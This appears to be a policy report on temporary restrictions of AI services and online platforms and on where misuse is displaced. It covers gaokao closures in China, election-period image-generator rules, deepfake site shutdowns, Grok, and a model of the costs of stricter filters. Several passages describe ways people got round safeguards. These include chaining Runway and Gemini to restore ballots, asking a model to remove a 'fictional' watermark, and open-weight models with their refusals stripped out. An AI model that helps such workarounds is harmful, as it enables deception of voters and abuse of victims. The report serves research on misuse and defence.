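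People may not drop out at all when a close substitute is available. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, after the Capitol attack, and the site was offline for several weeks. Horta Ribeiro's group later studied browsing data from about 113,000 Americans and found that Parler users' activity on fringe social networks as a whole did not fall, because they used sites such as Gab and Rumble more. Parler's users were moving from one lightly moderated network to another, while people leaving r/The_Donald had to give up Reddit's large audience and easy supply of newcomers.

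Europol's campaigns against jihadist channels on Telegram show that persistent removal can make it harder for networks to move to other apps. Europol, the European police agency, held "action days" in 2018 and November 2019, in which police flagged propaganda for Telegram to remove. In a report published in 2021, Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter compared the jihadist networks before and after each one. The 2018 action had little lasting effect, but the 2019 action severely disrupted the networks, and supporters of Islamic State struggled to rebuild them on smaller apps. Telegram kept removing channels daily after the second action, which probably caused much of the disruption, so the result isn't evidence that a two-day crackdown works.

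A 2025 study by Horta Ribeiro's group, the largest comparison of temporary and permanent bans, examined 165 bans on 101 influencers. After a year, Google searches for a banned influencer were an estimated 63 percent lower than they would have been without the ban, and views of the person's Wikipedia page were 43 percent lower. Attention fell after both temporary and permanent bans. Because searches and page views don't depend on which platform the influencer uses, they also capture interest from followers who moved to another one. But platforms often ban people at the height of a scandal, when attention would soon fall anyway, and the comparison with other influencers can only partly correct for that.

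Booters that returned under new addresses recovered only a fraction of their visitors, and an influencer who loses an audience for a month may not get it back either. But the operators of Kiwi Farms and the organisers of Stop the Steal kept enough of their core members to rebuild. A short ban is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect on someone who depends on casual followers than on a group whose members will look for one another.

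## Temporary restrictions on AI systems since 2024

The clearest temporary restrictions come from China, where chatbot companies turn off some features during the gaokao, the university entrance exam. Companies elsewhere have tightened their rules around elections, usually with vaguer dates.

### Exam hours in China

About 13.4 million students took the gaokao in June 2025. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped recognising photographs during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen still read photographs but would not answer a question about a test paper, and its notice said the service was frozen during exam hours from 7 to 10 June.

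The blocks differed in how much they covered, as City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) recounts.

| App in June 2025 | Photographed exam questions | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi (Alibaba) | Notice that the service was closed | Still recognised |
| Quark (Alibaba) | Question-answering off | Still recognised |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Upload rejected as breaking the rules | Landscapes still recognised |
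| Kimi (Moonshot) | Refused | Refused |

A block that covers only exam questions depends on software that can tell them from other pictures, so a user might get past it by disguising a question. Kimi's block covered all pictures, which prevented this but also stopped people who wanted to identify a plant or read a menu.

It is unclear who ordered the closures. Doubao's 2025 notice referred to "relevant requirements", which suggests an official instruction. When reporters asked in late May 2026, Baidu and iFlytek said they had received no such instruction, though iFlytek's representative still expected all the major models to be restricted. Doubao's customer service already knew that photo-based problem-solving would stop.

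In June 2026, the two reporters at the Shenzhen school, 伍 and 霍, sent the same picture to Doubao from two phones. The iPhone received the notice about exam fairness, while the Huawei phone received only a message that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. After the exam began, they tried Yuanbao, Qianwen (the Chinese name for Qwen) and DeepSeek, and all three refused too. A student would have gained nothing by switching among the four. But the reporters tested only photographs of one mock paper, so the test doesn't show how often real questions got through or whether typed ones did.

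Honest users also lost the feature. Arab Times' *Chinese tech companies disable AI tools to prevent exam cheating* (2025) quotes a user on the social network Weibo who swore at the exam candidates because DeepSeek no longer accepted pictures and "I have to download ChatGPT again". OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so getting it takes some effort, but this user had evidently done so before. One complaint can't show how many people switched, but it does show that a substitute existed outside the group of companies that disabled their tools.

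Temporary closures are better suited to exam cheating than to other kinds of misuse. Almost all of the cheating has to happen during the exam, so it can't move to another time even though the dates are public. The closure is short enough for honest users to wait, and the largest Chinese companies closed at the same time, which removed the closest substitutes.

The same conditions make the benefit hard to detect. No public study measures the effect of these closures on cheating, and nobody could attribute a fall in cheating to them because exam halls have many other defences. In 2025 these included biometric identity checks, radio signal blockers and screening for devices, and Jiangxi province reviewed its video footage afterwards. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) adds that all 15 exam sites in Yangjiang used AI-assisted invigilation that year.

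The closures may have stopped very few acts of cheating, because they matter only when someone has already got a phone past the other checks. An organised cheat would probably send the picture to a helper outside, who could use a foreign chatbot or a model on a laptop, or ask a good mathematics student. So v, the share of acts that change venue, could be high among the few people able to cheat.

Some provinces finish the gaokao earlier than others, so on the last day the companies could use their own records to compare refused uploads in provinces where students are still taking exams with those in provinces that have finished. More refusals where exams are still under way would be a rough sign of attempted cheating.

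### The 2024 presidential election

Before the November 2024 US election, most image generators had rules against deceptive political pictures but enforced them unevenly. In March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on four generators and got election disinformation in 41 percent of its tests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that by August ChatGPT was refusing to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box, while the chatbot on the social network X had few such limits.

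One company imposed something close to a crackdown, apparently without announcing it. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned 200 news headlines about eight politicians into 400 prompts. They sent every prompt to three image generators each week from August to the end of November 2024.

Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, blocked almost no requests until late October. Its blocking rate then rose to about 64 percent, and to 96 percent for requests about people on the presidential tickets. The stricter blocking lasted until two weeks after the vote. OpenAI blocked between 15 and 20 percent of requests for most of the study, and also rewrote prompts to remove politicians' names. StarryAI blocked none of its 7,200 requests.

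Averages over the whole study don't show this window. Stability AI blocked 15 percent of requests and OpenAI 17 percent, so the two look about equally strict. But a researcher who tested Stability AI only once, in mid-October, would have concluded that it was unrestricted.

StarryAI was also an unusually close substitute. Greene and colleagues tested its modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, a model that Stability AI had released for anyone to download. If Stability AI refused a request, the user could therefore get a similar picture from StarryAI.

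The study doesn't show whether anyone did. It measured responses to test prompts, many of them harmless, such as a request for a photograph of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, on the campaign trail. The 64 percent therefore partly measures what honest users lost. Greene and colleagues also cite OpenAI's figure of more than 250,000 rejected requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the vote. That figure has the same problem and may count one user many times.

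### The 2026 midterms

Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election content. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic then presented as election measures was enforcement they already had in place. OpenAI kept its existing bans on political advertising and mass-produced campaign messages. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic described its automated classifiers and its team of investigators as "always-on".

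OpenAI's Election Operations Center was more clearly temporary. According to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), it brought several teams together to watch for misuse and respond quickly, and OpenAI planned to keep it open until all the votes were counted. That is a better stopping point than election night, though the dispute over the 2020 election continued after the count.

By 20 October, two weeks before the vote, the company had also changed its image generator to produce cartoon-style drawings instead of realistic images when users requested pictures of election interference or pictures that might discourage voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that this leaves room for illustration and social commentary. It gives no end date, so the change may be permanent.

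Drawing a cartoon is a milder restriction than refusing the request. A satirist still gets a usable picture, while someone trying to convince voters that there is a four-hour queue gets one that few people would mistake for a photograph. But that person can switch to another image generator as easily as if ChatGPT had refused.

### What the Brennan Center found

In the spring, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, asked six image generators for fake election material, and all six produced some. The researchers repeated the prompts in October and found real safety improvements at only one company, as Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*.

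In the spring, OpenAI's ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes, and its faster version would remove a "fictional" watermark from a forged government memo when asked. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by October the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused to make it.

Two other tools had become more permissive. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that Gemini's images had become more realistic but still carried an invisible watermark, and that the remaining tools had changed little.

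The Meta AI result is weaker evidence than the Gemini one because the same prompt can succeed one week and fail the next with no change in policy. In 2024, about 82 percent of the prompts that OpenAI blocked at least once got through in more than half of the weeks. One refusal in April and one success in October could be chance, whereas a missing watermark is more likely to be deliberate.

The quality of a substitute can change during a crackdown, which changes how much harm the crackdown prevents. Suppose OpenAI's cartoon rule stops 1,000 deceptive pictures, but people make 400 of them with a rival's system instead. If the rival's visible watermark makes each fake 60 percent as harmful, the displaced harm equals that of 240 unwatermarked pictures, and the net reduction is 760. If the rival then drops the watermark, the displaced harm rises to 400 and the net reduction falls to 600, even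 though OpenAI has changed nothing.

Offenders can also use two tools in sequence. When the Brennan Center's researchers asked Runway, a video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. They uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did, so the restricted tool had still produced most of the final image. The same method might turn a cartoon into a photograph if another generator will redraw it, though the researchers don't describe trying that.

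Grok, the chatbot on X, replied that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities", which showed one gap in the restrictions. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review described a similar "patchwork of restrictions" after researchers asked six image generators to place 15 public figures at a protest. Such gaps were much less of a problem during China's exam closures, because the main domestic companies refused the same kind of picture during the same hours.

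Even OpenAI's improvement had limits. At the end of October, the ratings company NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator had made pictures repeating falsehoods about midterm candidates in 80 percent of its tests. This need not contradict the Brennan Center, because OpenAI's cartoon rule covers pictures of election interference and pictures that discourage voting, and an embarrassing fake of a candidate may be neither. If so, an offender could keep using the same tool and target candidates instead of the voting process.

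Image rules also don't cover text. In October OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Investigators found the operation through ordinary monitoring. A two-week window would miss most work of this kind because it starts too early.

### Reviews after the vote

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published a month after the vote, states that misuse of its chatbot Claude "remained rare". On Election Day, more than 5 percent of American conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting. That was about ten times the share in a week sampled before mid-October, which Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put at 0.51 percent.

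In that earlier sample, requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002 percent of conversations. If misuse had then grown as fast as ordinary election talk, it would have reached 0.02 percent, which is ten times the earlier share but still rare, at one conversation in 5,000.

The earlier figure is also imprecise, because 0.002 percent of the 250,000 conversations Anthropic analysed is only five. If the rate stayed the same, a second sample of that size could easily contain anywhere from one to ten. To tell whether misuse rose or fell during an election, a company needs a much larger sample, or one that concentrates on conversations its classifiers have already flagged.

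A count can also be low because classifiers missed the more careful offenders. In Anthropic's tests before the election, two Claude models correctly handled at least 99.8 percent of 600 single requests, half of which were harmful. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step methods of influence campaigns, the two models responded properly 90 and 94 percent of the time.

Outside counts don't show whether the restrictions reduced misuse or displaced it. By 26 October NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, but the tally includes claims made without AI. In early December, after the vote, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily made fake newspaper front pages with false stories about European leaders. That test is weak evidence of how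 American misuse changed after November, because it involved different politicians and a different kind of fake.

### China's three-month campaign

In April 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also began a much broader three-month campaign against the abuse of AI. The first phase targeted the supply of tools, including unregistered AI services, apps that undress people in photographs, and lessons in cloning faces or voices. The second targeted uses such as spreading rumours, impersonating people and running fake accounts.

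In June the regulator said that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. These figures show a large campaign, but they partly reflect how hard officials were looking, as did the recorded drug crime in Camden.

The campaign removed about 260 items for every account it penalised. Unless the penalised accounts had posted that many each, many of the people whose content was removed kept their accounts and could post again. Any lasting effect would be hard to isolate because permanent rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect that September, soon after the campaign was due to end.

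### Holding back a model to buy time

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its ability to hack software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems first. This head start lasted about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

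A delay like this can reduce harm even if every attacker waits until it ends. Suppose 1,000 computer systems have a flaw that the new model can exploit. Defenders with the model repair 100 systems a week, and attackers who obtain a similar model break into 50 unrepaired systems a week until none remain.

| Head start | Repairs a week | Still vulnerable when attackers begin | Systems broken into |
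|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 333 |
| Six weeks | 100 | 400 | 133 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 833 |
| Six weeks | 10 | 940 | 783 |

In the first pair of rows, the head start prevents 60 percent of the break-ins, although it discourages nobody. In the net-effect formula, t is 1 because all the misuse moves to a later date, but r, the harm of each postponed act relative to the original, is only 0.4. In the second pair, where defenders are slow, the same six-week head start prevents only 6 percent of the break-ins.

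How useful the window is therefore depends on what defenders do with it. Organisations outside the programme get no early access, and they may be worse off at first, because attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That weakens the case somewhat, because defenders mainly need help finding flaws.

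Epoch AI also estimated that the jump was about seven months ahead of the trend. If other developers keep to the trend, one company can hold such an advantage for roughly seven months at most, whatever its own release date.

OpenAI applied the same idea to the midterms by offering state election authorities and voting-machine makers free access to its models for cyber defence, so that they could look for weaknesses before the vote. A delay would give them time to make lasting repairs, but it would do less against election propaganda, because warning voters about one false story gives them little protection against the next.

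Some early evidence on misuse of the stronger models comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders used its older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. In that case, someone was trying to copy the model's abilities by training another system on its answers.

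This fits the view that restricted access and the later safeguards worked, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three months by the end of August. The cases are also only a selection of the most notable operations that Anthropic detected. Some offenders may have stayed with older models because those were cheaper and already good enough for fraud or propaganda.

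## Where AI misuse went when a service closed

Three closures in 2025 and 2026, all mainly concerning sexual deepfakes, were meant to last, unlike the exam closures in China. A deepfake website shut down, a model-sharing site deleted its models of real people, and X restricted the pictures its chatbot Grok would make. Because people who misused these services had no reopening to wait for, the cases can't show how much misuse a temporary closure would postpone, but they are the closest evidence on v, the share of misuse that moves to another venue.

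### MrDeepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-made, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed permanently after losing what its operators called a "critical service provider". *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the two events as one shock and studies what happened next on three other forums.

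The researchers call two of the three sites A and B to avoid sending them visitors. The third is a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make or find sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86 percent were requests for fakes, mostly of private individuals such as wives, coworkers and classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts for 48 weeks, 23 of them after the House vote. For each deepfake section, they built a synthetic control from the same site's other pornographic sections. This accounts for anything that affected a whole site, such as the 11 days in April when 4chan was offline.

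| Section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 (lowest possible) |
| Forum A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 (lowest possible) |
| Forum B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 (lowest possible) |
| Forum B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 (lowest possible) |
| Forum B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
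| Forum B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 (lowest possible) |

A "new" contributor is anyone who hadn't posted for two months. To calculate p-values, the researchers treated each of the other sections as if it had been the affected one, then ranked the sections by how sharply each departed from its own control. 4chan had only ten sections to rank, so the lowest possible p-value there was 0.1.

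Deepfake activity on these forums didn't fall. Over the 23 weeks, the extra posts amount to about 23 percent of all posts in forum A's deepfake section during the study, 15 percent on the 4chan board and 5 percent in forum B's AI section.

It is much less clear that the increase came from MrDeepfakes, because nobody followed individual users from one site to another. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week. If all its contributors had moved to forum A and kept up that pace, their posts would account for less than a fifth of the increase there. The comparison is rough, since MrDeepfakes specialised in finished videos and may have been busier towards the end. But much of the increase probably had another source, perhaps the steady improvement of AI tools, which a control built from ordinary pornography can't account for.

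Better tools would also fit the timing on forum A, where deepfake posts began to rise above the control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the Act, or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their illegal content by 16 March. When they moved the start of the analysis to that date, the gap hardly changed (763 posts a week), so the rise doesn't depend on the date they chose, but its cause is still unknown. The American law and the shutdown came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects.

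The design could exaggerate the increase in two ways. The Act also covers real images shared without consent. If it discouraged people from posting those in the comparison sections, the deepfake sections would seem to grow by comparison. Users on forum B also label their own posts, and some may have switched from "celebrities" to "AI-generated" without posting more.

The study also can't show total posting across all sites. Posting on MrDeepfakes stopped, and the researchers chose the other three sites because they were known to host deepfakes. They counted posts and contributors, not viewers. When police seized booter sites, most visitors never found the replacements, and something similar may have happened to MrDeepfakes' audience. The closure could have reduced how many people saw deepfakes even while posting rose elsewhere.

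The study also doesn't test the law in full force, because the platforms' duty to remove images began only in May 2026, eight months after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three forums were taking images down. The duty may change little on 4chan, where posts disappear within days anyway. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts on 4chan and Reddit from June to November 2025 and found that many users knew about the new laws but weren't worried by them.

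### From Reddit to MrDeepfakes to 4chan

MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its r/deepfakes forum. The forum's users needed a new site then, whereas larger forums already existed when MrDeepfakes closed in 2025.

MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes from that board between late January and early March 2026, and 56 percent of them showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 percent in earlier studies. This doesn't prove that the closure changed whom people targeted, because the earlier studies looked at other sites. But anyone who did move from MrDeepfakes to 4chan was no longer bound by a rule that gave private individuals some protection, so this displacement could be malign.

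The board was still busy nine months after the shutdown. Cui and colleagues' data average nearly 14,000 posts a week, compared with about 10,000 in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study, though the two teams collected posts differently.

### The models that Civitai deleted

Civitai is a website where people share image models and adapters, small files that tune a general model to a particular style or person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 of its files and found that 33,804, or 15 percent, were made to reproduce real people. In May 2025 Civitai banned such files, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of sexual deepfakes "at least temporarily". The site's card payments still stopped on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to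 Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period before deleting models, and volunteers used it to copy the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and that more than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models.

That is about a tenth, but v could be much higher. The reporter could count only the copies he could trace, and volunteers probably saved the most popular models first. If the 5,000 had accounted for 60 percent of all use, the ban would have removed nine-tenths of the models but only two-fifths of the use. But the copies had generic names such as "Test model", so casual users searching for a celebrity wouldn't find them.

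The notice period matters for temporary closures too. People warned that a download site will close can save the tool itself and use it throughout the closure, whereas users of an image generator can only stock up on pictures.

A month before the ban, on 23 April, Civitai had tightened its general content rules. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) tracked 23,947 image models across eight sites, all advertised for uses, mostly sexual, that major sites prohibit or restrict. The day after the change, a large batch of Civitai's models appeared on an archive site with no published content rules. The archive collects models from other sites, so the batch shows that the models remained available, but not that their makers or users had moved, although *Monet* calls it a rapid migration. Makers added 451 such models to Civitai in April and 446 in May, which suggests that few makers left. By the end of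 May 2026, about 12 percent of the models in the study were still available after their original site had banned them.

### Grok before and after the restrictions

In December 2025 a growing number of X users asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 pictures Grok generated in the last week of the year. Its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 percent.

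X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, although the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). The share had therefore already fallen before the announcement. Either X had introduced the measures quietly, or the payment rule had driven away many abusers.

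The number of abusive pictures may have fallen more than their share. Verified users made 22 percent of Grok's pictures before the payment rule and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics doesn't report totals, so as an illustration, suppose Grok had been making 1,000 pictures a day, 530 of them showing people in minimal clothing. If verified users carried on at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, Grok would then make 220 a day, fewer than 22 of them showing people in minimal clothing.

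The same company offered a substitute. AI Forensics reports that Grok's own website could produce far more explicit material than the version on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. People were already using the website for this before 9 January, and there is no count of users before and after that date, so nobody can tell how many moved there from X. A company that restricts a feature in one product should at least restrict it in its others on the same day.

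Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined what remained on X from 19 February to 27 March. Of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made a picture, 1,526, or about 3 percent, contained a sexualised image of a real person, made at the user's request. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person shown. The researchers left out another 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, possibly because X had removed them. If all of those were abusive, the share would be just under 6 percent.

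The figures of 53 percent and 3 percent do not show that abuse fell, because AI Forensics counted every picture of someone in minimal clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only sexualised pictures of real people made on request. The daily figures from Fontana and colleagues show that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks.

Moving from X to a private app also changes the harm. AI Forensics found that 95 percent of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, so a fake could appear directly under the victim's own photograph. A private app may produce a more explicit picture, but the user has to publish it separately, and some never will. So q in the net-effect formula, the harm of each displaced picture relative to one made on X, could be above or below 1.

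### Models that anyone can download

People who lose access to a company's service can turn to an open-weight model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 language models published between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the trained refusals, plus 8,164 repackaged copies. These originals appeared at a rate of about 89 a month until November 2025 and 338 a month after that. The count covers one hosting site and relies on an AI classifier that nobody checked against human judgement. Two studies from 2025, which used other methods, found about 8,600 and 11,000 such models.

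Deleting one of these models achieves little, because each has more than two copies on average, often in other people's accounts. A planner should assume that some substitute will be available throughout any crackdown, and ask how good it is.

The best open-weight models can trail the best closed ones by only months, as Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) note in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. If the gap is six months, a crackdown in December can keep offenders from abilities that appeared after June, but not from older ones. Many offenders will be further behind. Forty-one percent of the modified models and copies that 10a Labs found were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and models of that size are much weaker than the best open ones.

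The gap between open and hosted models used to matter for everyday crime. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that two open models were worse than two of OpenAI's hosted models at writing malicious code and phishing emails. Open models have improved greatly since then, and making scam emails or sexual fakes doesn't require the latest model. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each image and video on the 4chan board. It attributed about 42 percent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family, which dates from 2022, and two-thirds of the videos to another open model.

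AI companies' threat reports are a poor source on whether offenders switch services. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. For scams, blackmail and intimate images, it notes that systematic data on how common the harm is remain limited. A company may learn that an offender also used a rival's model, for example if the offender mentions it in a chat, but it usually can't track people after it bans them.

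### How many people would follow?

Many people who misuse a convenient tool may not bother to replace it. Running a model at home takes some skill, and a person who typed one request to Grok on a whim may not want to learn. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, points out that image tools with basic safeguards, such as ChatGPT, have been "far less visibly abused at scale". But ChatGPT's pictures appear in private chats, where abuse is harder to see than on X.

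The 10a Labs data are better evidence that convenience matters. The number of new applications built on modified models began to climb in mid-2025, several months before the number of models jumped. The rise coincided with the spread of simpler ways to install them. Before that, many models were available, but few people were building anything with them.

People who lack the skill to make fakes can ask someone else to make them. Before the ban, Civitai users could offer a reward for a model or picture they couldn't make themselves. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found 4,847 such offers over 15 months, including 323 for depictions of real people. On the 4chan board, a requester needs only a photograph, and a small group of producers makes the fakes for free. The busiest producer made 780 in 41 days. Some requesters also learn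 to make fakes themselves. Medeiros and colleagues link 56 percent of the cases in which a newcomer began making fakes to experienced members who teach others.

Lack of motive probably stops more people, but those people do less of the harm. Fontana and colleagues' 1,526 cases came from 839 users, of whom 669 appeared only once. The other 170 accounted for 56 percent of the cases. If X had blocked all these requests, and every one-time user had given up while every repeat user had gone elsewhere, four in five people would have stopped, but v would be 0.56. If nobody postponed any requests, the benefit would disappear once each displaced picture did about 1.8 times as much harm as the original. However, these users had already stayed through two rounds of restrictions. The December users probably included more casual ones, so v may have been lower for them.

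People who do switch may end up with a worse tool. Wang and colleagues compared 170 of the specialised image models with the general models they were built on. On requests in their own speciality, the specialised models' pictures scored 3.42 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.07 for the general models' pictures. Someone who loses a specialised model can therefore still do most of the damage with a general one. However, the scores don't measure how closely a picture resembles a particular person, which is where an adapter made for that person should help most. Civitai's ban may therefore have made a bigger difference than the scores suggest.

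Having to use a worse tool also hinders some kinds of misuse less than others. A crude fake of a classmate can humiliate her as badly as a polished one, so an old open model may replace the closed service almost perfectly. An attacker who needs the newest model to break into a well-defended network may have to wait months for an equally capable open model.

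## Setting a schedule for AI safeguards

Suppose a chatbot service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its normal filters catch 60 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly block 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones. A stricter setting catches 85 percent and wrongly blocks 1 percent. If the company used the stricter setting for a risky two-week period, it would stop 350 more harmful requests and block about 1.26 million more legitimate ones.

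| Requests blocked per day | Normal | Stricter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| Legitimate | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |

Over a 14-day window, the stricter setting stops 350 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 1.26 million more legitimate ones. If displacement cancels 35 percent of the gain, the company prevents about 228 harmful acts, with roughly 5,500 wrongful blocks for each. Without any displacement, there would still be 3,600 wrongful blocks per harmful act prevented. Halving the stricter filter's error rate to 0.5 percent would help more than eliminating displacement, reducing the ratio to about 2,500 even with displacement unchanged.

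Companies do make this trade. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the model's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Filters can be more accurate than the invented ones, however. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a first check that uses little compute passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second, more careful one. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. But that system screens for a narrow range of dangerous subjects, and fraud is harder to recognise because a scam email can look just like an honest one.

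### Name the harm and its dates

The planner should first write down who is likely to misuse the system, how, against whom, and between which dates the misuse would be worth their effort. That period is often longer than the event itself. For an American presidential election, it can run from September, when some states begin early voting, to the inauguration in January. Yet OpenAI announced its cartoon rule two weeks before the 2026 midterms, and Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, reported on the company's monitoring centre only six days before the vote.

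Next, the planner should check counts from earlier years, as with the booter attacks at Christmas. If the company's own logs show no seasonal rise, the case for a window is weak.

### Judge whether the misuse can wait

The invented service can now compare two kinds of misuse, exam cheating and fraud. Suppose that in both cases a quarter of the blocked acts move to another service and do just as much harm there. Suppose also that all of the year's exams fall within the fortnight, and that no exam cheats wait for it to end, but fraudsters move half of their acts to before or after it.

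| | Acts prevented by a 14-day window | Wrongful blocks per prevented act, window | Wrongful blocks per prevented act, all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam cheating | 263 | 4,800 | 125,000 |
| Fraud | 88 | 14,400 | 4,800 |

Keeping the stricter setting all year makes no sense for exam cheating, because it would annoy users for another 50 weeks without preventing any cheating. For fraud, a permanent setting prevents three times as many cases per wrongful block as a temporary one, because fraudsters can't wait for it to end. But this overstates its advantage, since some fraudsters who would have waited will look for another service instead. If all of them did, the figure would again be 14,400 wrongful blocks per case prevented. The company might also reject a permanent setting because it would cause about 33 million wrongful blocks a year.

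The idea that waiting depends on the offender's purpose should apply well to AI, but the numbers transfer poorly because the weather study's estimate is for street crime and no study has measured postponed misuse after a temporary closure by an AI company. A planner should therefore try several values for the amount of waiting and see whether the decision changes. For fraud in this example, the window is worse than permanent tightening however much offenders wait, provided the same share switches services under both.

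### Choose what stays on and what rises

Safeguards that take months to build, or that barely inconvenience honest users, belong in baseline enforcement. These include identity checks, logging and a team of investigators. For a two-week crackdown, a provider can make a filter stricter, assign more staff to monitor it, or close more features.

If a selective control isn't ready when it is needed, a company may end up blocking everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

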